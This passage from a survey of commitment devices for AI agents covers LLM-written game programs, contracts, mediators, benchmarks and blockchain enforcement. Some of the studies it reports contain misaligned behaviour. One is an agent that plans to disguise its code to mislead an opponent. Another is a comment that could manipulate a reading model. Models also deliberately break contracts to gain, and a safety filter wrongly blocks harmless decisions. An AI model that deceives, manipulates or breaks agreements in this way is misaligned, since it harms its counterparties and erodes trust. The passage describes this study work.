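The researchers measured code-reading during play by tracing whether each program used the text of its opponent's code in its calculations. This was most common in the first round and then dropped sharply. In the prisoner's dilemma, programs also became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which depends only on past moves. In the Coin Game, programs grew more complex until the last round, when they became slightly simpler.

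The researchers also put the average payoffs into replicator dynamics, starting with equal numbers of the three types. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from this starting mixture and from others. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation may have survived there because tit for tat is easy to program, whereas the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time, which is harder to program.

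These labels describe the agents' instructions, not their behaviour, so a stable population of "deceptive" agents might cooperate most of the time. The calculation also compares only three sets of instructions given to one model, whereas a program equilibrium has to withstand every program a player could submit.

### Transparency or reciprocity

The cooperation in these games may have little to do with commitment. The agents met repeatedly, so the prospect of later punishment could have sustained cooperation without any code-reading. The shift from code-reading to tit for tat also suggests this. The study had no comparison group of agents playing the same games with their code hidden, so it could not separate the effect of commitment from that of repeated play.

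Two tit-for-tat programs aren't quite in equilibrium. Over ten moves they earn 30 points each. A player who switches to a program that cooperates nine times and defects on the last move earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, because the game ends before tit for tat can retaliate. A program that read its opponent's code could spot the planned defection and refuse from the start to cooperate. The agents had this option and mostly stopped using it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call their outcomes approximate program equilibria, and in this case a player could gain 2 points on top of 30 by switching.

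The set-up also made serious code-reading difficult. Kimi K2 could analyse a program well, but it had access only to the one its opponent had used in the previous round, not the one it was about to face. The program Kimi K2 wrote did receive the opponent's current code, but had to examine it with simple tools such as text searches and a parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, DeepSeek-V3 wrote each player's program independently, with no earlier rounds to learn from, so the players were closer to strangers. The programs then played 20 moves. The instructions told the model to judge the opponent's code by features such as its similarity to the player's own. Across ten runs, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After both had cooperated on a move, they both cooperated on the next one in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also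 suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive, so reciprocity could explain this result too.

### Code written to mislead

The instructions to DeepSeek-V3 suggested a few quick checks, such as counting how often "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the opponent's code. An opponent could get past that check by adding the word "cooperate" a few dozen times where it has no effect.

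Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one deceptive agent's plan in full. Before the ninth round of a Coin Game, the agent noticed that its selfish opponent followed a predictable rule for choosing coins. It planned to predict the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and pick the move with the best result. To hide this, it planned to add a decoy function that looked like a simple coin-grabbing rule, give the real functions bland names and describe the program as a slightly improved version of an ordinary strategy.

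Most of the planned disguise is missing from the program. The code has no decoy and no misleading comments, perhaps because the instructions for the programming step banned comments. The loop that predicts the opponent's reply appears undisguised at the end. The example is better evidence that a model will plan to deceive a reader than that it can succeed.

SPARC can't show how well such tricks would work on a language model, because obfuscation removes helpful names, while a deceptive programmer would supply false ones. Unlike a program that relies on proofs or simulation, a language model reads the comments and names along with the logic, and any of them might sway its judgement. A comment could even contain instructions addressed to the model.

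### The model behind the script

A readable script reveals little about the model that wrote it. In the playing test, Kimi K2 couldn't interfere with a program once it had started, so the script committed the agent for ten moves. Afterwards, the model could write a completely different program. Reading a cooperative program therefore let an opponent predict how it would play that game, but not what would replace it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that, in practice, outsiders may be able to send a deployed model questions without seeing its weights, or may know only that two agents belong to the same family of models.

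*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why agents can't exchange their weights instead of programs. A network that took another network's weights as input would have to be enormous, and the other network would have to be larger still to read it in return. Weights are also a poor description of behaviour, because rearranging a network's internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does.

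Their alternative is to express each agent's policy as source code and have a language model interpret it. The agents take turns. On each turn, one agent's model reads the other's program and writes its own in response. The system runs the new program to check for errors and plays it against the other program. The model then uses the error messages and payoffs to revise its program. At the end, the system keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff.

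Lin and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on three coordination games, in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one game, the best pair of choices earns each player 11, but both can lose 30 if their choices don't match. The programs quickly found the best outcome in all three games. The researchers also tried a game in which two agents must collect food together on a grid. Results there were unstable and got worse in later stages, so the system went back to the programs from the sixteenth step.

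In these games, neither player can gain at the other's expense, so neither has a reason to cheat. The method would probably not produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The model reads the opponent's code while writing its own program, but that program doesn't read any code when it plays. Defection is the best reply to any program that ignores its opponent's code, so successive best replies would lead to mutual defection. Conditional cooperation requires a program, or a model acting for it, to check the opponent's final code when they play.

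One program from these tests also contains a comment addressed to the other player, which ends, "Please keep playing 0." The request was harmless because both players wanted the same outcome, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a comment like this could be an attempt at manipulation.

### Strategies in plain language

In Glass, each player submits a short strategy in English instead of code, and a language model reads both texts and decides what the first strategy would do to the second. The game is a dictator game, in which one player either splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it. Every pair of strategies plays twice, swapping roles the second time.

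Together, the two turns form a prisoner's dilemma. Glass scores money on a logarithmic scale, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. With 60 units to divide, a player scores 6.87 if both share, 7.55 by taking from someone who shares, 4.11 if both take, and 3.43 by sharing with someone who takes. The players have no shared history, so any conditional cooperation must come from reading the strategies. This removes the main ambiguity in the Kimi K2 experiments.

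Glass entered nine strategies and used Claude Opus 4.6 as the reader. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other strategy would share with it, won with 59.1 points. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that always took came last with 40.4. Glass then varied the payoffs while keeping the model's decisions fixed. When all nine strategies started equally common, conditional cooperators came to dominate whenever the benefit of receiving a share exceeded the cost of giving one. That includes the payoffs of the two charitable funds, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other side 2. However, universal taking is still an equilibrium, as it is in program games.

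Two copies of Mirror could consistently both share or both take. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for two DupocBots, but for two Mirrors, Claude chose sharing. Glass attributes that choice to the model that interprets the strategies, not to the strategies themselves.

Different models mostly agreed in their readings. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. They disagreed on borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counted as reciprocal. Misreadings can lead to large losses, because a player loses about five times as much by not receiving a share as by giving one. A commercial model's safety filters may also stop it from reading a text. Claude Fable 5's filters wrongly blocked eight decisions involving a harmless strategy, and an older model had to make them instead.

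Strategies that read each other correctly may still fail to cooperate. One of the nine, Cooperation coalition, takes from players who share unconditionally, because unconditional sharing makes exploitation profitable. Another, Chivalry, takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Both share with Mirror, but they take from each other because they differ on how to treat unconditional sharers.

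Glass's results also depend on a single model, with no stake in the game, reading each strategy and carrying it out as written. A player can't publish a generous strategy and then take the money, because the model makes the decision. If each agent instead read the other's strategy and then made its own choice, the published strategies would be promises that either agent could break.

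## Payment contracts and mediators tested on AI agents

An agent that controls its own moves can publish a cooperative strategy and then defect. A payment contract leaves agents in control but makes defection expensive. A mediator is a third party that follows a published rule and moves for every player who delegates to it. Neither device requires agents to read each other's code, and language models cooperate far more often with them than without.

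### How the two devices work

Suppose the two players in the running example sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator an amount t. Their payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **Defect** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

A player facing a cooperator earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. A player facing a defector earns t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If t is greater than 1, cooperation earns more in both cases, so it now strictly dominates defection. With t at 1.5, for example, a lone defector and its victim each earn 1.5. No money changes hands when both players cooperate.

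The players must be able to afford t, and the payment must be worth about as much to the recipient as to the payer. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this is often not the case, for instance when the payment is an object its owner is emotionally attached to.

A mediator works without payments. In the running example, it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other earns 2 by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. So a player never earns less by delegating, but it has to hand over control of its move.

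Mutual defection remains an equilibrium with either device. A player gains nothing by delegating to a mediator if the other player refuses to delegate and defects. If a payment contract needs both signatures, signing it also achieves nothing when the other player won't sign.

### Why both sides must agree

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, found that binding offers of payment don't always lead to efficient outcomes, even when the players have complete information and contracts cost nothing. This is a reason to ask for the recipient's signature, even though few people object to a promise of money.

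*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the problem with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only player 1 swerves, player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns 2. If only player 2 swerves, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 0. If both swerve, both earn 0, and if neither does, each loses 10.

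Player 1 promises to pay 20 to player 2 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. That outcome would now leave player 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash. Player 1 will therefore go straight whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, while the players' combined payoff falls from 3 to 2. Although the promise offers player 2 a payment, it works as a threat, and player 2 would have refused it if given the choice.

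A similar move can undo cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose defecting against a cooperator earned 3.5 instead of 3, the other payoffs stayed the same, and the players had promised each other enough to sustain cooperation. Player 1 could replace its promise with two others. It would promise to return whatever player 2 has promised to pay, which cancels the incentives player 2 offered, and to pay player 2 a further 1.1 for cooperating, regardless of what player 1 does.

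Player 1 then does best by defecting. Player 2 cooperates because cooperating earns 1.1 and defecting earns 1. Player 1 ends up with 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation, but the combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.5. Either player can secure almost 2.5 this way by paying just over 1. Mutual cooperation can't give both players that much, because it yields only 4 in total.

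In the running example, the same move earns slightly less than 3 − 1 = 2, so it isn't worthwhile. It is profitable only if a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, and here both gains are 1. If each player promises to pay 1 for the other's cooperation, neither can do better by changing its promise, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues' summary is therefore too broad when it says that unilateral payments won't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) cite a narrower 1997 result by Ziss, which rules out the efficient outcome only in certain prisoner's dilemmas.

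A promised payment can leave its recipient worse off. In an example from Geffner and colleagues, two players each choose A or B. Both earn 0 if they choose A, and both lose 2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, player 1 earns 10 and player 2 loses 3, so they could share a total of 7. But player 1 need only promise player 2 a payment of 1 if both choose B. If player 1 chose B, player 2 would then lose 2 whichever option it chose. Both choosing B would therefore be an equilibrium, and player 2 would be worse off than if both had chosen A. The simplest repair, which Tewolde and colleagues trace to work by Yamada in 2003, is to make promised payments binding only if the players accept them.

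Now suppose either player can cancel all promises before anyone acts. Player 1 can offer 6, which gives the players 4 and 3 when both choose B. If player 1 offers anything else, the players cancel the deal and choose A. Geffner and colleagues consider this power unrealistic because it lets one player void another's binding contract.

They propose promising payments in small instalments instead. Each player can promise only up to a fixed amount per round, and the promises continue only if everyone agrees. With a limit of 1, player 1 reaches the same deal in six rounds. If player 1 stops early or changes the terms, player 2 ends the promises and both choose A. The limit keeps this punishment credible because a player who leaves A while the other stays loses 2, which a single promise of 1 can't make up for.

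Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, instalments let players in a finite game reach any outcome that has the highest possible combined payoff and that everyone prefers to some existing equilibrium. The players still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and each wants the larger share. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default, such as an equal split, for when they can't agree.

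### Six models and four dilemmas

The first experiments with such contracts used agents that learn by trial and error, as in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt and colleagues, 2024). Agents in this line of work bargained only over a number in a fixed contract, according to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). Tewolde and colleagues note that some of Haupt's contracts rule out inefficient equilibria but tend to divide the gains unequally.

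Language models can write the terms themselves. In CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, each agent proposed a contract that set how much a player taking each action would pay the other players or collect from them. The agents then voted for all the proposals they found acceptable. The proposal with the most votes went forward, with ties broken at random, and took effect only if every agent signed it. Agents chose mediators by the same vote, and each agent then decided whether to delegate to the one chosen.

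The benchmark compares these devices with two that involve no binding commitment, repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met different partners each time and could see each partner's record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

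Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

- **Public goods:** three players each decide whether to put one unit into a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two players each choose a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, with 2 added for the player who chose it and 2 deducted from the other.
- **Trust game:** player 1 decides whether to invest more money with player 2, whose business multiplies it by four. Player 2 decides whether to share the proceeds.

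The table shows average payoffs on the scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (universal cooperation). The last column shows the result after replicator dynamics, starting from equal numbers of each model. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't calculate it for reputation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
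| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts had the highest average, and their advantage was largest in the three-player game. They helped little more than repetition in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition beat them in the trust game. After replicator dynamics, all three came close to full cooperation. Agents that deal with each other regularly may therefore have little need for contracts, especially once the less capable models have dropped out. The case for contracts is stronger among strangers, because reputation did much worse than repetition.

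The agents seem to have cooperated out of self-interest rather than goodwill. When another model classified their written reasoning, the most common justifications were their own payoffs and what the other players would rationally do. This is encouraging, because cooperation based on self-interest should continue when agents are told to maximise points.

Weaker models caused many of the failures. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best option but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". Both models also did poorly with contracts in a fifth game, a stag hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium and the players only have to coordinate on it. Every other mechanism solved that problem for them, so Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated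 for weaker models.

Good contracts were also hard to write for the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. In the trust game, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed to write a contract that could sustain cooperation in only 50% to 67% of cases. Part of the reason may be that the temptation to defect is large. Player 2 earns 20 by keeping everything and 10 by sharing, so the penalty for defecting alone must exceed 10 to deter it. A penalty of 2, which is ample in the prisoner's dilemma, would still leave Player 2 better off keeping everything.

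Signing a contract can also leave an agent worse off than having none, which the overall averages don't show. In the public goods game, each player earns 1 if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone cooperates. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than it would earn if everyone defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.62, but Tewolde and colleagues do describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

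Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, which for reputation means the version with the fuller records. Universal defection is also still an equilibrium. Their replicator dynamics started from an equal mix of six models, most of them already willing to sign contracts, so they didn't test whether contracts could spread among agents that always refuse them.

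### Favours that come due later

Players in CoopEval act at the same time, but in many real deals one side must go first and trust the other to reciprocate. Wyse and colleagues built the CT-Bench benchmark to study such deals.

Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. Entering a square costs a chip of its colour, and each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and two green ones for the neutral start and finish. Only a player who finishes scores, getting 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. To cross squares of the other colour, players can agree to pay for each other's moves later. These promises aren't binding, so a player who has already received help can refuse to return it.

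The researchers used 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player could finish alone, and on another 20, each needed two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red could finish alone but Blue needed help. Six models from 2025 each played against a copy of themselves. They had up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- **Code:** the players agree who will pay for which squares. A program makes the payments automatically, and a player who can't pay scores zero.
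- **Natural language:** the players make the same kind of agreement, but it remains a conversation. Before each move, a separate model reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- **Points:** each player can promise the other up to 20 of the points it gets for finishing.

The table gives averages across all models and boards. Inequality runs from 0, when both players score the same, to 0.5, when one gets everything. A promise counts as broken if a player didn't honour it when it came due, whether by choice or for lack of chips.

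| Contract | Share of highest possible joint score | Inequality | Both players finished | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.18 | 60% | 32% |
| Code | 0.89 | 0.12 | 79% | 29% |
| Natural language | 0.75 | 0.21 | 57% | 33% |
| Points | 0.78 | 0.17 | 62% | 30% |

Code contracts did best on every measure, but they hardly changed how often players broke their remaining promises. They worked by reducing the need for such promises, which fell by 38%. The delay also seems to matter. In another version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot, which left less room for betrayal, and code contracts raised the joint score only from 0.81 to 0.84.

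Without a contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises, while Qwen3-30B broke 94%. Each model played only against itself, so the study doesn't show what happens when a reliable agent meets an unreliable one. Most models also played each board only once per contract type.

Natural-language contracts led to slightly worse results than no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 46% of the time with a natural-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a code contract. The model that interpreted the agreements made three errors in 1,155 approved moves, so misreading wasn't the cause. The agreements also covered about as many squares as the code contracts did.

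Both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed, so the players still had to trade. They proposed half as many further deals with natural-language contracts as with code. When they declined a trade, they cited the existing agreement 94% of the time under natural-language contracts, compared with 74% under code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on their written agreements. An incomplete contract can therefore do harm if the parties treat it as complete.

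When only Blue needed help, code contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that Red may have failed to spot deals that would have opened a better route. Both players beat what they could have scored alone on none of these boards without a contract, and on only 6% with code contracts, 9% with natural language contracts and 10% with points contracts.

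Points contracts gave the stronger player more room to demand a larger share. In 39% of the points contracts on the unequal boards, only one player received any points from the other. Red always opened the negotiations, and it secured about 60% of the promised points even when the players' positions were equal. Code contracts produced more even terms. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 on the unequal boards, letting the players see each other's positions helped Red exploit Blue's dependence, raising Red's net gain in promised points from 5.1 to 12.9.

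### Contracts without enforcement

The best results so far come from contracts that execute automatically, but *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without enforcement. In the simulation, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language. Over 11 weeks, they alternate between payments and deliveries while ingredient prices change and some supplies spoil or get lost. Either side can break the agreement at any time.

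Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 15% of the resulting contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. In one highly unpredictable version of the simulation, only 3 of the 9 model pairings reached agreements that benefited both sides on average. In another version, 7 did, and in the other four, all 9 did. The models didn't include clauses for what should happen if something went wrong, such as a discount for late delivery, unless told to, and these clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

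To test whether models keep agreements, the researchers gave them ready-made contracts and had them deal with a program that complied for as long as they did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. As suppliers, the models broke it first in 16% to 42% of games, compared with 2.8% for a program designed to comply whenever it could. They broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate.

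GPT-5.6 Sol gained by breaking contracts, earning an average of 366 as a customer, while the compliant program earned 344. The models had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and the supplier had no way to punish a customer who skipped the final payment. When the researchers told the models not to break contracts first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, both breaches and earnings fell sharply. Instructing an agent to behave honestly therefore lowers its earnings, and a principal whose agent faces no penalty has a reason to leave the instruction out.

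The models were less willing to tolerate breaches by others. When the other side defected from the start, they defected too in at least 89.5% of the relevant games, although Claude Opus 5 lost money as a supplier before it stopped delivering. Enforcement makes the most difference for agents that keep their word only when it suits them and expect the same of others.

### What the tests take for granted

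Enforcement in CoopEval and CT-Bench is free and almost perfect, because the software running the game records exactly what each player did and adjusts the scores itself. Nobody refuses to pay, bribes the model that interprets the agreement, or disputes whether a player defected. Real enforcement costs money and sometimes fails. If a defector has only a 50% chance of paying a penalty, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect on average, so t in the running example would have to exceed 2 instead of 1.

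The tests also assume that everyone affected is a player, so a higher score always counts as an improvement. Tewolde and colleagues mention the risk of collusion, and one of their games illustrates it. They describe the traveller's dilemma as a contest between two sellers who choose prices from 2 to 5, where the seller with the lower price wins more of the market. The models saw only the numbers. In this description, the contracts that raised the score from 0.06 to 0.71 helped the sellers keep their prices up, but the benchmark did not measure the effect on customers.

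## Escrow, blockchains and checked proofs as enforcement

Payment contracts did well in experiments partly because the software running each game enforced them perfectly. Outside a laboratory, a commitment binds an agent only if four things are true. The code that the parties inspected must be the code that runs. That code must control the action, so that the agent can't do the same thing through another account. Any reports of outside events that the code relies on must be correct, since a contract that pays on delivery will pay wrongly if the evidence of delivery is false. And where enforcement relies on a penalty, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from defecting.

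### How large a deposit must be

Suppose that each player in the running example hands over a deposit d before play and forfeits it if a judge finds that the player defected. The judge catches a defector with probability 0.8 and wrongly convicts a cooperator with probability 0.05. Forfeited money goes to neither player. Against a cooperator, a player expects 2 − 0.05d from cooperating and 3 − 0.8d from defecting. Against a defector, both figures are 2 lower. In either case, cooperating pays more if

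0.75d > 1, or d > 1.33.

With a deposit of about 1.33, an honest player loses about 0.07 on average to wrong verdicts (0.05 × 1.33). Mutual cooperation is then worth 1.93 instead of 2, which is still much better than the 1 from mutual defection.

More generally, if the judge catches defectors with probability p and convicts cooperators with probability q, the deposit must exceed 1/(p − q), and honest players lose at least q/(p − q) each. Players also can't use the deposit while it is locked up, and the table includes an assumed cost of 5% of the deposit for this. The last column shows how much remains of the 1 unit that each player gains from mutual cooperation.

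| Chance of catching a defector | Chance of convicting a cooperator | Smallest deposit | Lost to wrong verdicts | Cost of locked money | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.33 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10.10 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

If a judge convicts honest players half as often as guilty ones, the wrong verdicts alone cancel the entire gain. A judge who rarely convicts anyone does honest players little direct harm, but the deposit must be so large that locking it up takes up half the gain.

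Judges may also be corrupt. A guilty player would pay up to d for an acquittal, so a larger deposit makes a larger bribe worth paying. Paying forfeited deposits to the other player would cancel out the average cost of wrong verdicts, but each player would then profit from getting the other convicted.

A deposit is also a fixed sum, while the gain from defecting may vary. If defecting usually gains 1 but occasionally gains 20, a deposit of 1.33 fails to deter it when the gain is 20. Sun and colleagues warn that systems that monitor behaviour and penalise defection are weak against such extreme payoffs, and they mention a $20 million blockchain loss caused by this kind of mismatch.

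### Investments made by smart contract

Players don't need a judge if the promised action is a payment and the money is already in a smart contract. Nobody can change the contract's rules once it is running on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The money can move only as those rules allow, so the inspected code is certain to control the payment.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) studies what players can achieve with such contracts. Each player commits to a reaction function, a rule that gives the player's own action for every combination of actions by the others. The prisoner's dilemma has only four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, do what the other player does, and do the opposite. The rules refer to actions, not code, so two agents can cooperate even if their programs are very different.

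An outcome can occur only if it is consistent with every player's rule. If both players in the running example commit to matching the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that the players will get the outcome they both prefer, mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2. Neither player can then gain by switching to another rule, because the other would match a defection. No other pair of rules supports mutual cooperation in equilibrium.

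In games with two players, the rules can support any outcome that gives both players at least their maxmin payoff, the most that a player can guarantee in the ordinary game whatever the other does. In the running example that payoff is 1, which rules out outcomes in which one player defects while the other cooperates. But unequal deals become possible again when players can choose how much to contribute. Suppose two players can each invest up to 10 units, and each unit invested returns 0.75 to both. If both invest everything, each gets 5. If one invests 5 and the other 10, the first gets 6.25 and the second gets 1.25. Each can guarantee only 0, so this deal is an equilibrium outcome too.

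Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that every outcome can arise in equilibrium if there are at least four players, or three with at least three actions each. The players' rules can be so intricate that any deviation leaves no consistent outcome, which they assume is worse for everyone than any agreement. A real contract would more likely return the deposits, and some players might prefer that to the agreed outcome.

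To exclude implausible commitments, Gudmundsson and Hougaard consider safe rules, which guarantee a player at least its maxmin payoff whatever the others do. Matching is safe in the running example because it earns 2 against cooperation and 1 against defection, while a promise to cooperate unconditionally could earn 0. If a game has any equilibrium in safe rules, it also has one whose outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Such an equilibrium exists if the players' most cautious actions form a Nash equilibrium, as mutual defection does in the prisoner's dilemma.

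Some games have no equilibrium in safe rules. In one example, each player can make a demand that earns 3 if the other gives in. The player who gives in earns 1, and would earn 0 from any other response. A player using a safe rule must therefore give in, so either player can secure 3 by committing to the demand. They can't both get 3, so at least one of them always has a reason to change its rule.

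Conditional investment is the most practical use. In the three-player public goods game described earlier, each unit invested returns half a unit to everyone, and each player can invest up to 10 units. In the ordinary game nobody invests, although each player would earn 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 if everyone invested 10. Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend a rule under which each player matches the average investment of the others, rounded down. If one player instead commits to investing nothing, the only consistent outcome is that nobody invests, and the free-rider gets nothing. A player who commits to 9 brings the others down to 9 and earns 4.5 instead of 5.

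Rounding up lets players undercut one another, even though it seems more generous. A player who commits to 9 while the others round up still gets 10 from each of them and earns 0.5 × 29 − 9 = 5.5, which is more than 5.

To put this into practice, each player would submit a rule and deposit the most that it is willing to invest. A coordinating contract would find a set of investments consistent with all the rules, make them and return the rest. This is easy when every rule tells its player to invest more as others invest more, because the contract can start from the highest investments and lower them until they are consistent. The deposit here is the money the player promised to invest, not a penalty for failing to act.

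### Intermediaries who see commitments first

Before a commitment on a public blockchain takes effect, it passes through a block producer, who decides which of the transactions users submit to include and in what order. Block producers can read waiting transactions, simulate the results and insert their own transactions just before or after them. The profit from this is called maximal extractable value, the standard term also used by Sun and colleagues, who all worked for blockchain organisations or investors.

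For example, an agent's contract might offer to buy an asset at any price up to 100 when the market price is 60. A block producer who sees the offer can buy the asset first and resell it to the agent for nearly 100. The contract works as written, but the agent loses most of its gain.

An auctioneer can do something similar in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who has seen both bids can add a fake one of 99 and collect 99.

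Intermediaries can also leave out commitments. Sun and colleagues expect agents to try to keep rivals' commitments from reaching a mediator, for instance by flooding the network. A mediator that takes bribes runs little risk, because there may be no single agent with enough information to prove that it cheated. Moving to a blockchain doesn't remove such intermediaries, although it lets anyone check the contract's rules.

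Cryptography can keep commitments sealed until it is too late to react to them. Reaction functions suit this approach because the players don't have to read one another's rules before the coordinating contract opens and combines them. The players would still need a penalty for anyone who seals a rule and then refuses to reveal it.

### Work that a blockchain can't observe

A smart contract can verify that a payment arrived on its own blockchain, but it can't check whether an agent translated a document properly or a hotel kept a room. Somebody has to report such events, and a false report makes the contract pay the wrong party. Blockchain developers call the source of these reports an oracle.

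Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a simple answer for agents that hire one another on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Their proposed standard works as follows:

1. The client creates a job and names an evaluator and a deadline. The client and the provider (the agent that will do the work) agree on a price.
2. The client puts the full price into escrow.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work.
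4. The evaluator approves it, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator does neither by the deadline, the client can get the money back.

Either side may change the price before the client pays, so a provider could raise it from 100 to 1,000 just before the payment goes through. The client must therefore state the amount it expects, and the payment fails if the price differs.

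The fee acts as the provider's deposit. Suppose that doing the work costs c, and that the evaluator rejects bad work with probability 0.8 and good work with probability 0.05. Doing the work pays better than submitting bad work only if 0.75 times the fee exceeds c, so the fee must be more than a third higher than c. If the evaluator rejects everything, no fee is high enough to make doing the work pay.

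The standard allows the client to be the evaluator, which lets a dishonest client take the work and then reject it to avoid paying. An outside evaluator takes that decision away from the client but may be careless, corrupt or absent. If the evaluator doesn't respond by the deadline, the client gets a refund and the provider isn't paid.

In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, one developer objected that a bad evaluator's rejection is final and proposed having three reviewers decide by majority vote. If each reviewer had the error rates above and erred independently, the majority vote would catch 90% of bad work and reject under 1% of good work. But three copies of the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes. An evaluator can also be a program that checks a mathematical proof, if someone can express "the work is done" precisely enough to prove it.

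### A proof for every action

A more ambitious design checks an agent's actions before they happen. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission.

The two sides first write their agreement in a formal language. Spending commitments, including fees, must never exceed 2,000 euros. The passport may go only to the designated consulate. Every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an appointed expert, here a particular AI model with a fixed prompt. The agency earns a separate 300 euros once all three nights have confirmed bookings and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros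 back.

The agency's agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the 300 euros in escrow. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use one of the contract's tools, such as booking a hotel or sending the passport.

Before signing, both sides use remote attestation to check which software the Airlock is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key inside the chip. Each side then compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. They have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but not whoever owns the machine.

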